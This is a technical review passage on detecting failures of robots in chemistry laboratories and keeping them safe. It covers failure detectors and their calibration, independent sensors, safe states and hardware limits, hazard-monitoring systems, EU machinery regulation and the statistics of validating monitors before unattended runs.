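On the real robot, thresholds set in the original scene worked badly in changed scenes, where some detectors flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues argue that some of these alarms were justified because the robot was slow or jerky. Setting thresholds from successful runs in the changed scene is meant to solve this, but someone must first supervise the robot through enough of those runs.

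Several of the illustrated alarms came as the mistake happened, for example when a part slipped from the gripper. An alarm at that point can stop a towel-folding robot from wasting time, but it is too late to keep a dropped beaker from breaking.

Römer and colleagues' FIPER system raises an alarm only when both the observations are unfamiliar and the planned movements are uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation. To assess uncertainty, it generates a batch of possible movements and calculates their entropy, a measure of how widely they scatter over the available options. Two tight groups of movements, one on each side of a beaker, have low entropy even if the groups are far apart.

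Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks with blocks and other shapes, and on real robots that folded a rope and pushed a chair. They also tried raising an alarm when either score was high, and compared thresholds with and without a conformal guarantee:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Guaranteed | 72% | 16% |
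| Both scores are high | Not guaranteed | 91% | 35% |
| Either score is high | Guaranteed | 98% | 82% |

The 91% that Römer and colleagues emphasise comes from a threshold that their guarantee doesn't cover and that flags about one in three successful runs. Even the version with the guarantee flagged 16% of successful runs, although they had set limits between 1% and 10%. The tests included changed scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover either. For the real robots, they had only 10 successful runs per task, which is too few to support a limit below 1 in 11 by the counting rule above.

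In Lee and Har's independent tests, FIPER's entropy score separated failed from successful runs well in two sets of tasks with moved objects, but did worse than guessing in a third. Lee and Har tested each of FIPER's scores separately, so combining the scores might work better.

SAFE-CHEM's developers doubt that methods like FAIL-Detect and FIPER suit the handling of glassware. Neither team tested laboratory glassware, and both systems can only detect differences that remain after an image is converted to an embedding. Xu and colleagues found that their scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. The score might therefore barely change when a transparent vial is a few millimetres out of place.

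### Calibrating for changed conditions and missed failures

Podolinsky and colleagues measured how often conformal limits hold. They ran 14 tests in simulation, each with some tasks held back from training and calibration. As in the worked example, they set a standard threshold from the highest score in each run. This threshold met its false-alarm limit on familiar tasks in 57% to 71% of the tests, but on the held-back tasks in at most 21%.

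The VLA-TuG detector sets limits on both false alarms and failures not caught in time. It reads the policy's internal values and learns from recorded failures, using only the part of each recording before the mistake. When the recordings can't support both limits, it gives no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 tests. When it gave one, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases, depending on the target.

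If no suitable threshold exists, the laboratory learns before the run that the detector isn't good enough for the job. Caution is also needed on real hardware, because VLA-TuG caught only 26% of failures in time on a real robot with a new task, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%.

Another remedy is to calibrate on varied runs. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the runs used to train and calibrate a failure detector. On a real arm controlled by π₀, this raised a score that combines precision and recall from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over a wide range of thresholds. But calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. With a second policy, the varied runs raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. Varied calibration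 runs seem worth collecting, but they don't make a weak detector dependable.

### Choosing a response to an alarm

The best response depends on what caused the alarm and on whether the next movement can be undone:

| Response | What favours it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The failed step changed nothing, as when the gripper closes on air | The robot repeats the same mistake |
| Look again from another angle | Glare or an obstruction probably caused the alarm | The arm has to move close to glass |
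| Switch controller | Simple rules can finish the step, and the object's position is known | The switch comes mid-movement and tips something |
| Pause | Waiting does no harm | The chemistry continues |
| Call a person | The state is unclear or the next step is irreversible | Nobody comes in time |

When perception is doubtful, the easiest response is usually to move the camera and take another image. A reflection will move across the glass, while a real liquid surface will stay at the same height. A second view doesn't help if the camera is miscalibrated, because the software will misplace the vial in both images. AEGIS sends unusual pipetting images to a VLM for a second assessment instead of taking a new view.

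Retrying a pour might add the reagent twice. Even after a missed grasp, the software should limit the number of attempts. A policy that starts from random noise may move differently on a second attempt, but a rule-based controller given the same wrong position will fail in the same way.

A fallback controller needs information that doesn't come from the suspect source. SAFE-CHEM's simulator could supply exact positions, but on a real bench the vial's position often comes from the camera that caused the alarm. If that position is wrong, a rule-based controller that uses it can drive the gripper into the glass, just as the policy could have. A better option is to retreat along a path the arm has already travelled, or to use a fixed rack whose position a technician has taught the controller. The controller also needs separate rules for an empty gripper and for one that holds an open vial.

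Pausing is easy for the robot, but whether it is safe depends on the chemistry. Calling a person is the most flexible response and the easiest to overuse. With 200 good runs a day and a false-alarm rate of 5%, staff would answer about ten unnecessary calls daily. It makes sense for the robot to look again first and call someone only if the doubt remains or the next step is irreversible.

The timing of the alarm limits the choice of response. If SAFE-CHEM's window advances once per command, at 50 commands a second, the eight high readings needed for an alarm take at least 0.16 seconds. An arm moving at 10 cm per second travels 1.6 cm in that time, more than the width of many vial openings. Slowing the arm near glass gives the detector more time to raise the alarm before a collision.

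A robot's response to low confidence can also depend on what it is about to touch. Zollo and Zemel sketch such a rule for a simulated robot putting a wine bottle on a rack. The robot stops only if its confidence is unusually low for that stage of the task and its gripper is either touching an object or within a few inches of one. In one run, the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over, in time to call a person, but in another it would have interrupted a successful grasp. A laboratory could similarly check the robot's confidence just before each grasp, pour or release, while the arm can still back away.

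VLA-TuG also predicts what kind of failure is coming, and Podolinsky and colleagues suggest choosing the response to suit the riskiest of its top three predictions. On a real robot with new tasks, however, its top prediction was only 8% more accurate than always naming the most common failure. In two demonstrations, the system paused the policy, moved the gripper towards the right place and let the policy continue successfully. Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often such corrections work.

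### Failures that raise no uncertainty

In some of SAFE-CHEM's insertion runs, the vial ended up slightly out of place in the rack, but the ensemble's variance stayed below the threshold, so the system didn't switch controllers and the vial stayed badly seated. The policies' outputs were similar because a vial that sits a little too high or at a slight angle looks almost the same in their inputs as one that is in place.

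Policies trained on the same demonstrations can also share a mistake. If every demonstration used the left-hand beaker, all 15 policies may still reach to the left after someone swaps the two beakers. Their outputs then vary little, and the scene is too similar to the demonstrations for a distance-based detector to flag it. Lowering the threshold would mostly add false alarms.

A wrong position estimate can have the same effect. In the earlier example, a 2-degree camera tilt shifted every estimated position by 17 mm. If an ensemble receives only the estimated position, all its policies get the same wrong value. As long as that value lies within the range covered in training, the policies agree on a smooth movement to the wrong place.

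To catch these failures, the robot has to check the result of the step in another way. After inserting a vial, it could press lightly on the cap and compare the height at which it meets resistance with the height expected for a fully seated vial. If the cap is 4 mm too high, the robot can stop before its next movement knocks the vial over. SAFE-CHEM similarly proposes adding force sensors to detect a bad insertion before the vial falls. A swapped beaker needs a different check, such as a barcode or a weight, because the force on the gripper may be normal.

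## Protection that does not depend on the camera

A second vision model that checks the first adds less protection than it seems to, because both can be wrong for the same reason. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several protections at once. For example, a reflection that hides a liquid surface in an image hides it from every model that receives that image.

Suppose each of two models misses 10% of faults. If the misses were independent, only 1% of faults would be missed by both. But suppose half of each model's misses, 5% of all faults, happen because the image doesn't show the fault. Both models miss all of those and, by coincidence, about 0.3% more, for a total of about 5.3%. A third model of the same kind would only reduce that to about 5.0%.

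Different kinds of sensor can also fail for the same reason. *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a mobile robot that inspects vial racks with a camera and a gas sensor. The camera missed an uncapped vial in the farthest slot, and the gas sensor missed uncapped vials in the farthest slots. The robot inspects the rack from one position, so distance weakened both signals.

Even an accurate sensor can miss an error in the recipe. If a unit error makes the software request 10 mL instead of 1 mL, a balance check that takes its expected value from the same recipe will still pass. The limit on how much a step may add has to be independent of the recipe, such as a maximum that a chemist set for the vessel.

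### What other sensors measure and miss

| Sensor | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in the pipette | Whether the tip draws up liquid or air, or is blocked | Which liquid it is and where it lands |
| Capacitance at the tip | When the tip touches a liquid | How much liquid moves, and sometimes the difference between foam and liquid |
| Balance | Mass gained or lost | What the substance is, and whether it landed in the vessel |
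| Temperature probe | Temperature at one point | Hot spots elsewhere, or the liquid itself if the probe has slipped out |
| Gas detector | Vapour that reaches the sensor | Solids, liquids that barely evaporate, and vapour that the ventilation removes |
| Force or torque sensor | Contact and load on the arm | Very light objects and the contents of a vessel |

Most pipettes have a cushion of air between the plunger and the liquid. When the plunger rises, the air pressure drops and liquid flows in. A 50 mm column of water then keeps the pressure about 490 pascals (roughly 0.5%) below room pressure. If the tip was above the liquid, air flows in instead and the difference disappears. Measuring this pressure can therefore reveal a missed aspiration of clear water, which was hard to see with AEGIS's webcam. Small transfers are harder to judge because a 10 mm column in a small tip lowers the pressure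 by only about 98 pascals.

Capacitive sensing measures the capacitance, or ability to store charge, of an electrically conductive tip. The capacitance jumps when the tip touches a water-based solution. The liquid handler uses this signal to determine how far to lower the tip, and can also detect that a source well is empty before starting the transfer. Solvents such as hexane give a much weaker signal.

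Force sensors can reveal a badly seated vial, but they are poor at detecting a dropped one. Dropping an empty 15 g vial changes the load on the arm by about 0.15 newtons, far too little to trigger a collision sensor set to 10 newtons. Veeramani and colleagues write that neither force sensors nor the laser scanners on mobile robots detect small hazards on the floor, such as vials, spills and contaminated gloves.

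Chemical instruments can also miss errors. *Safe-SDL* retells a case in which an automated synthesis made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the target. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next reactions and produced a complex mixture. A second mass spectrometer would have made the same error, so the remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which responds to the arrangement of the atoms rather than to their total mass.

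### Weighing a 1 mL transfer

Suppose a robot has to add 1 mL of water to a vial wrapped in foil to protect a light-sensitive compound. The source bottle is empty, so the pipette draws up air. The camera records a clear tip entering and leaving the vial, just as it would in a successful transfer. The foil hides the liquid level, and the liquid handler logs 1 mL as dispensed.

The vial stands on a balance that reads to 0.001 g. The software stores the reading before the transfer, waits for a steady reading afterwards and subtracts. At room temperature, 1 mL of water weighs 0.998 g. To allow for pipetting error and evaporation, the software accepts a gain between 0.95 and 1.05 g:

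| What happened | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mL of water reached the vial | 1.00 g | Correct pass |
| Nothing came out | 0.00 g | Stop |
| Only 75% came out | 0.75 g | Stop |
| The bottle held ethanol | 0.79 g | Stop |
| The bottle held 5% salt solution | 1.03 g | Wrong pass |
| The water landed on the pan beside the vial | 1.00 g | Wrong pass |

A barcode on the source bottle may identify the salt solution, and a camera may detect the puddle. The camera and the balance complement each other here because neither relies on the signal that misleads the other.

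The balance needs its own check. When the arm first puts the vial on the pan, the reading should rise by the vial's known mass. If it doesn't, the balance is faulty, the arm has missed the pan, or someone has supplied a different vial.

Missed dispenses are harder to detect by weight in plates. If each of 96 wells should receive 50 microlitres of water, the plate should gain 4.8 g, and missing one well reduces that gain by 0.05 g, about 1%. A pipette that delivers 1% too much to every other well would almost exactly offset the missing water. Weighing the plate after each row of 12 wells solves most of this problem, because a missed well then reduces the expected gain by about 8%.

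### Choosing a safe state for each step

When a sensor finds a fault, a system can stop the arm, as AEGIS does about 13 seconds after a failed dispense, but a heater stays on while the arm is stopped. If a 100-watt heater is warming 200 mL of water and no heat escapes, the temperature rises about 7 °C a minute. A ten-minute pause would take the water from 25 °C to nearly boiling.

Each step therefore needs its own safe state, chosen before the run:

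| Step | What continues if the arm stops | Possible safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Heating a mixture | The heater adds energy | Heater off, stirring and cooling on |
| Adding a reagent that releases heat | Reagent already in the flask reacts | Pump off, stirring and cooling on |
| Pouring a volatile solvent | Vapour escapes from the open vessel | Vessel upright, cap on if possible, fume hood running |
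| Changing the medium on cells | The exposed cells dry out | Fresh medium added, lid on, plate in the incubator |
| Carrying an open vial | The vial can fall or tip | Vial level, gripper closed, brakes on |

Switching everything off would be wrong for most of these steps. If the stirrer stops during an addition, unreacted reagent can collect in one part of the flask and react all at once when stirring resumes. If the gripper opens when it loses power, it drops the vial.

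A robot has to keep moving to reach some safe states, which is a problem if the alarm concerned the arm or its camera. Planning can reduce this risk. For example, a cell-culture robot could check that fresh medium is loaded and that a fixed pump works before it removes the old medium. The pump could then cover the cells with fresh medium even if the arm had failed. The safe state also has to last until someone arrives, which may be twelve hours later on a night run.

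Adding a reagent gradually can make a reaction safer to stop. Suppose a reaction in 200 mL of a water-like mixture releases 60 kJ. If all the reagent goes in at once and no heat escapes, the temperature rises by about 72 °C. If the reagent goes in evenly over 30 minutes, the reaction releases about 33 watts, which a 50-watt cooler can remove. If the pump stops halfway, half the reagent is still in the pump and cannot add heat. This works only if the reagent reacts about as fast as it is added, so a slow reaction needs a different plan.

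### Limits that software cannot override

A hardware limit works even if the control software has crashed or is sending harmful commands. An over-temperature cut-out has its own probe and disconnects the heater at a fixed temperature. A watchdog timer cuts the power if the control computer stops sending a regular signal. An interlock removes power from the arm when someone opens its enclosure. The size of a container can also act as a limit. A pump with a 5 mL syringe and no automatic refill can't add 50 mL, whatever command the software sends.

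For pressure vessels, *Safe-SDL* recommends relief valves and rupture disks (thin plates that burst at a set pressure). Neither needs a sensor or computer, but both need a pipe to carry the released vapour somewhere safe. *Safe-SDL* also describes materials experiments that exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. A person can't react that fast, and neither can the vision systems in this field, many of which take seconds to give an answer. In such cases the equipment has to limit the available energy from the start.

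These devices need to be independent, just as sensors do. If the cut-out and the normal controller read the same temperature probe, both will fail when the probe slips out of the flask.

### Watching people and fire: Chemist Eye

Other cameras monitor the room rather than the experiment. *Chemist Eye*, from the University of Liverpool, has two kinds of monitoring station. One has a small computer, a colour and depth camera, and loudspeakers. Its software detects people and measures their distance, and a vision-language model answers questions about their clothing and posture. The other has an infrared camera that measures temperatures from 20 to 400 °C at chosen places, such as a hotplate.

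If a person isn't wearing a lab coat, the system stops the mobile robots, plays a spoken warning and starts a ten-minute countdown. If the person still isn't wearing one when the countdown ends, the system messages staff. After a suspected accident or fire, it alerts staff immediately and queries the VLM about where the robots should go. The robots' lithium batteries can make a fire worse, and a parked robot can block help from reaching an injured person.

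The developers tested the system on recordings from their laboratory. The better of two small VLMs correctly judged whether someone was wearing a lab coat in 97.5% of cases when the software combined three questions, but in only 74% when it asked a single yes-or-no question. Volunteers imitated accidents by kneeling or crawling. The best accuracy for these was 97%, and the answer took 6.7 seconds.

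Even 97% accuracy can mean many false alarms. If a station classifies a person's posture once a minute for eight hours and is wrong 3% of the time, it makes about 14 mistakes a day. It could easily misclassify someone kneeling to reach a low cupboard.

The reported 95% success rate for moving the robots covers the best results, in which the software gave the VLM a list containing only safe positions:

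| Emergency | Model | No list of positions | Only safe positions listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | LLaVA-7B | 7 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Accident | LLaVA-Phi3 | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Fire | LLaVA-7B | 7 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Fire | LLaVA-Phi3 | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Ordinary code had already handled safety by removing the dangerous positions from the list. A few more lines could assign each robot a different position from those left, without using a VLM that sometimes outputs a position that doesn't exist.

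The infrared camera is the most independent part of the system. Ordinary glass blocks the long infrared wavelengths it uses, so the camera measures the temperature of a flask's outer surface, and the liquid inside may be hotter. Shiny metal can also look cooler than it is. The 55 °C threshold used in the tests would trigger an alarm at any hotplate that normally runs at 80 °C, so each location needs its own limit.

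Chemist Eye warns of problems that few laboratory robots check for, and it can show staff where a problem is. It can't replace smoke detectors, emergency stops or a colleague in the room. Its developers say it is not ready for full-scale use as a safety system.

### Checking for spills and misplaced vials: PREVENT

PREVENT gives a mobile robot two cameras and two gas sensors that respond to volatile organic compounds, which include most common solvents. While the robot drives, a camera monitors the 70 cm of floor ahead and a gas sensor samples the air within about a metre. Before the robot picks up or puts down a rack, its arm moves to an inspection position and photographs the target. A small neural network classifies the scene as normal or hazardous. If it detects a hazard, a larger model identifies it, and the robot sends a picture to a person and waits.

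Veeramani and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 5,003 images and tested each sensor separately on three tasks. The small network was correct in 92% to 97% of runs. Most of its errors involved small transparent objects or the uncapped vial in the farthest slot. The larger model was correct in only 40% to 63% of runs without training on the laboratory's images, and in 90% to 98% with it.

The gas sensor was correct in 88% of runs while the robot was driving and 90% at the stations. Its alarm threshold was 2.5 parts per million, the average reading from sealed vials of acetone, ethanol and isopropanol. Isopropanol hazards often gave readings below this level. An average of safe readings is also an odd threshold, because some safe readings will normally exceed it. A laboratory would do better to set a separate limit for each solvent.

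The full system, which combines the sensors, handled all the test scenes. Single sensors failed in some of them, including a spill hidden under paper and a glove that suddenly appeared in front of the robot. In a final test, the full system made no errors in 30 runs with staged hazards and 30 without. Without PREVENT, the robot failed in every run with a hazard. However, a system that misses about one hazard in ten could still catch 30 in a row, and the staged hazards resembled those in the training images.

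The checks lengthened a drive by about 8% and the two rack-handling tasks by 15% and 57%. The added time is worth accepting where a collision could spill a toxic sample, though a 57% increase would matter in a busy workflow.

In PREVENT, a high gas reading stops the robot while it is driving, but the image model's output then determines whether a person is alerted. If the leak is invisible and the floor looks normal, the robot can drive on. Anyone copying this rule should change it so that only a lower gas reading or a person can clear a gas alarm. Otherwise, the camera can override the one sensor that doesn't depend on it.

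### How well multimodal models recognise hazards

Both systems use general models to recognise danger. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on this skill with images from a robot's head, torso and wrist cameras. The 164 tasks were set at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Some were harmless, while others required the model to stop and alert someone or refuse the task.

| Measure | Humans | Best model |
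|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 92.0 | 78.5 |
| Overlap with the experts' list of unsafe factors | 87.8 | 38.2 |
| Moderate- and high-risk tasks rated correctly | 94.5 | 77.1 |
| Overall safety score | 87.3 | 53.7 |

The best result in each row may come from a different model. The safety score averages ten measures of hazard recognition and planning, so 53.7 doesn't mean a model acts safely 53.7% of the time. In the third row, even the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, underestimated the danger in 22.9% of the riskier tasks.

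Multiple-choice scores did not predict the other scores well. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2 on the multiple-choice questions, but 41.7 and 51.2 on safety. When a model has to name the hazards itself, it must do so without hints from answer options.

Sun and colleagues also report that the models attended to opaque, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware. Their evidence is attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a model but don't prove why it gave its answer. Still, the finding fits the errors of PREVENT's image network. If several models share this weakness, using two of them will not provide two independent checks on a glass beaker.

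Higher resolution and close-up views from the wrist improved results, so some of the errors come from the images rather than the models. The models are also older than those available in late 2026, and GPT-4o graded some of the answers, often generously. It gave its own plans a score of 78.4, although only 32.9% of them matched the experts' plans.

### What Safe-SDL proves, tests and proposes

*Safe-SDL* describes three barriers between an AI planner and the equipment. The first is a list of operating limits, which sets the permitted temperatures, pressures, positions and chemical combinations. The second is a transaction procedure that locks the equipment, simulates the step, checks the simulated path against the limits, carries out the step and confirms the result with sensors. The third is a controller called a control barrier function, which operates during the step and corrects commands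 that would take the equipment past a limit.

The barrier function has a precise meaning. Let h be the distance from the limit, so that a reactor with a maximum of 80 °C has h = 80 − T. The controller allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

For a reactor with a limit of 80 °C, this means the temperature T may rise no faster than γ(80 − T). With γ = 0.1 per minute, the maximum heating rate is 2 °C per minute at 60 °C and 0.2 °C per minute at 78 °C. If the planner's command is 5 °C per minute at 60 °C, the controller reduces it to 2 °C per minute. The gap between the temperature and the limit then shrinks no faster than a decaying exponential, which never reaches zero.

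That guarantee comes from earlier control theory and is the only part of the framework with a mathematical proof. It depends on an accurate model of the reactor, a correct temperature reading and equipment powerful enough to satisfy the rule. If the probe reads 20 °C too low, the controller keeps the reading below 80 °C while the liquid approaches 100 °C. If the reaction alone heats the mixture at 3 °C per minute and there is no cooling, no heater command can satisfy the rule at 60 °C.

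*Safe-SDL* contains no experiments of its own. Its main evidence that planners need outside limits is *LabSafety Bench* (2024), a test with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios in which no model was flawless. This result supports the need for barriers but does not measure how well the ones in *Safe-SDL* work.

The main example in *Safe-SDL* is a planner that issues a command to add a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicts a temperature rise to 300 °C, so the system rejects the command, and the planner switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but gives no measurements, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

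The rest is a proposal, and much of it is sensible. It calls for confirming each step with a sensor, and the weighing check would fit there. The comparison with database transactions is limited because a robot can't take a reagent back out of a mixture the way a database can undo a failed change. For irreversible steps, the checks have to come before the pour, and the system has to respond to a failure by entering a safe state rather than rolling back.

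### Machinery law and robot standards in late 2026

In the European Union, the 2006 Machinery Directive still applies in late 2026. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces it on 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, though some official notices still give 14 January. Manufacturers will have to keep machines that learn while operating within defined limits, protect safety-critical software from tampering and treat malicious interference as foreseeable misuse.

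The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* is strictest about learned safety functions. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as well as machines with such systems built in.

It is less clear whether the rule covers a model whose weights stay fixed after training, as in most vision models. Gowling WLG reads the rule as covering any machinery that uses machine learning for a safety function. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Until the authorities settle the question, a builder who wants a camera model to protect people should plan for an outside assessment.

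AI-specific duties are also changing. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and made the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The EU's AI Act therefore no longer applies its full high-risk rules directly to such systems. Instead, the European Commission must write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission has until August 2028, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece that criticises the resulting gap in AI-specific duties. The general machinery rules continue to apply.

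Both the directive and the regulation exempt machinery specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. A rig that a group builds for one short project may qualify, but a commercial platform or a permanent installation probably won't. Workplace safety law applies whether or not the machinery is exempt.

A laboratory can also legally become a manufacturer. Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, which reports guidance from Cyprus's labour inspectorate, explains that anyone who substantially modifies a machine, by changing its use or level of risk, must repeat the conformity process. Adding a learned policy to a purchased arm could count as such a modification, especially if the arm then works among people or handles hazardous chemicals.

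ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the systems built around them, and ISO 13849 grades the reliability of safety controls. Its performance level d, a common target for robot safety functions, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If one person an hour entered a camera's view and its model missed 3% of them, it would fail about 30,000 times as often as that limit. In the United States, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no robot-specific standard, so employers rely on general safety duties, OSHA's laboratory standard and voluntary robot standards.

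For now, conventional devices with a known failure rate, such as laser scanners, interlocks and emergency stops, are the practical choice for protecting people. A learned model can request an additional stop or slow the arm, but it should not be able to cancel a stop or restart the machine.

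## Testing a system before it runs unattended

Interlocks and cut-outs can protect the people in the room, but a camera system running overnight can still ruin a week of experiments without anyone noticing. A developer's accuracy figure seldom shows how often this will happen on another laboratory's bench, so each laboratory has to test the system on its own.

### Listing faults and setting a limit for each

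For each step of the protocol, the team writes down what could go wrong, what would happen next and how they would detect it. *LabRobFail* (2026), a collection of more than 20,000 simulated robot runs in chemistry laboratories, sorts failures into perception, grasping, motion, logic and safety. These categories are a useful checklist because a team building a vision system will think of glare and missed vials but may forget logic faults, such as a well-executed pour at the wrong point in the procedure.

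Each fault then needs a tolerable rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a rule for automated driving that carries over well: accept the system only if the expected harm per hour or kilometre is below a set limit, at a stated confidence. A laboratory can count wells or runs instead. If a monitor is supposed to catch the fault, the rate to limit is

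unnoticed faults = fault rate × (1 − recall)

Suppose a cheap screening assay has one bad well per 96-well plate, and the monitor's recall is 64%, as in the offline test of AEGIS, the webcam monitor for pipetting. About 0.4% of all wells would then be wrong and unmarked. Chemists who retest every promising compound, and can tolerate losing one occasionally, might accept a rate of 0.5%.

Suppose a robot injects a toxic reagent, and the needle misses the flask in one run in 100. If the laboratory tolerates one unnoticed miss in 10,000 runs, the monitor needs a recall of at least 99%.

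### Planting faults

Simulators can produce thousands of faults, but they represent liquids too crudely for a final test. For a toxic reagent, the team can deliberately cause real faults using a harmless substitute that looks the same. In live runs, AEGIS caught partial dispenses of dye far more often than those of water, so a test with dye is weak evidence of how well a system will detect faults with a colourless reagent.

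Teams also tend to plant faults that are easy to stage. Setty and colleagues couldn't reliably produce a visible air bubble during a live run, so their live tests contain none. If nobody can stage a fault on the list, the team should assume that the monitor misses it until other evidence shows that the monitor catches it.

The position of a planted fault also matters. The normal wells in AEGIS's offline test all came from the beginning of a plate. If the faulty wells were further along, anything that changes across the plate, such as the camera's angle to the tip, could have helped separate the two groups. Choosing fault positions at random before the run prevents this.

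During the test, the team has to keep the software, threshold and prompt fixed and count every run. Setty and colleagues did this in their live tests, with five consecutive runs per condition and none excluded because of its outcome. A team that adjusts the threshold after each miss will eventually get a perfect score on the faults it has already studied, but that score doesn't show that the system will catch new ones.

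### Why random splits inflate scores

Developers often pool all their images and set aside a random fifth for testing. If 1,000 images come from ten plates, both the training set and the test set will almost certainly include every plate. Each test image then closely resembles some of the training images, with the same lamp, camera angle and scratches, and the model can score well by memorising those details. If someone planted all the faults on one afternoon, when the light was yellower, a model that responds to yellow light will also appear to detect faults.

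Altered copies of images can also make test scores misleading. *Speak, Start, See, Sense* describes a detector for misplaced vials that reached 96% precision. It was trained on fewer than 50 photographs, which software expanded to 205 images. The expanded set contains no more real racks or benches than the original photographs did. If copies of one photograph end up in both the training and test sets, the score partly measures how well the detector remembers that photograph.

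The remedy is to hold out whole groups. In a leave-one-plate-out test, the team trains on every plate but one, tests on that plate, and repeats this until each plate has had its turn. What the score measures depends on the group:

| Held out | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Random images | Performance on more images from the same sessions |
| A whole plate | Performance on a new plate under the same camera |
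| A whole day | Performance after ordinary changes in light, dirt and camera position |
| A whole laboratory | Performance in a room the model has no data from |

A group that will use the system in one room mainly needs to hold out plates and days. Holding out a laboratory matters more to a vendor or anyone who wants to move the system, and it requires data from several laboratories. With only two or three, the average depends heavily on which laboratories took part.

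Information from the test data can leak into a system's design even when the data are split carefully. Setty and colleagues held out whole plates, but they chose the number of PCA components using all 26 normal wells, including some from plates they later held out. The effect is probably small, but a final test set that nobody opens until the design is finished would prevent it.

European drug regulators may require manufacturers to maintain this separation. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, draft rules for AI in critical steps of medicines manufacturing, has a section on the independence of test data. According to the consultancy QbD Group's *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22*, manufacturers would have to record who opens the test data and how often, and keep it from the people who train the model. The draft doesn't cover research laboratories, but they could do the same with little effort.

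### How many alarms are real

Good recall is of little use if staff can't find the real alarms among the false ones. In the leave-one-plate-out test, AEGIS's image scores caught 64% of faults and flagged 60% of normal wells. On a 96-well plate with one bad well, a monitor with those rates would raise

95 × 0.60 = 57 false alarms

and an average of 0.64 real ones. Only 0.64 / 57.64 of its alarms, or about 1%, would be real. The same scores had a precision of 79% in the test, where most of the wells were faulty.

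The 60% figure comes from only ten normal wells, so the plate could plausibly produce from 29 to 79 false alarms. At best, about 2% of the alarms would be real. AEGIS passes these alarms to its VLM instead of halting the robot, so 57 false alarms would cost about $6. The number of needless pauses would depend on the VLM's answers.

For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about 0.7% of normal wells, or one in 150. This limit has to be tested on ordinary plates, because planted faults don't measure how often the monitor flags normal wells. If five plates contain 475 normal wells and the monitor flags none of them, the laboratory has reasonable evidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.7%, provided the wells are independent.

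### What small trials can prove

If a system fails in a share p of runs, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

Even after 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free runs gives this approximate upper limit. If one run fails, the team would need about 473 runs in total to show that the rate is below 1%.

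Recall estimates from small trials are even more uncertain. Setty and colleagues give a 95% interval of 57% to 100% for five catches in five trials. A monitor with a true recall of 57% would still catch five in a row about 6% of the time.

Whether that is good enough depends on the experiment. The table continues the two examples, with limits chosen for illustration:

| | Cheap screening assay | Toxic reagent |
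|---|---|---|
| Faults before the monitor acts | 1 in 96 wells | 1 in 100 runs |
| Tolerable unnoticed faults | 1 in 200 wells | 1 in 10,000 runs |
| Recall needed | 52% | 99% |
| Planted faults to catch without a miss | 5 | 299 |
| Tolerable false alarms | 1 in 150 normal wells | 1 in 20 normal runs |
| When the monitor can't tell | Mark the well and continue | Enter the safe state and call a person |

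If the system catches five errors out of five in testing, that is enough to run the screening assay unattended, but it gives almost no assurance for work with the toxic reagent. The toxic work can tolerate more false alarms per run because a needless stop does far less harm than a spill.

Direct testing is impractical for very rare accidents. To show that a robot releases a toxic substance in fewer than one run in 100,000, a laboratory would need about 300,000 runs without a release. It can instead test two barriers separately. About 3,700 runs without a dropped vial would show that the robot drops a vial in fewer than one run in 1,000. About 370 deliberate drops of water-filled vials into a tray, all contained, would show that the tray fails in fewer than one drop in 100. Each result holds with 97.5% confidence, so together they support a release rate below one in 100,000 runs with 95% confidence.

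This argument works only if the barriers fail independently. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that neglected dependencies can invalidate this kind of reasoning. For example, if the arm knocks the tray aside as it drops the vial, both barriers fail at once.

Trials are often not fully independent, because wells on one plate share a lamp, a camera position and a batch of tips. If m wells share a plate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the effective number of wells is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 96 wells per plate and a correlation of only 0.05, this divisor is 5.75, so 480 wells on five plates provide about as much information as 83 independent wells. If none of the 480 wells produced a false alarm, the test would show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3.6%. Ten plates run on ten different days therefore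 provide much more information than ten run in one afternoon.

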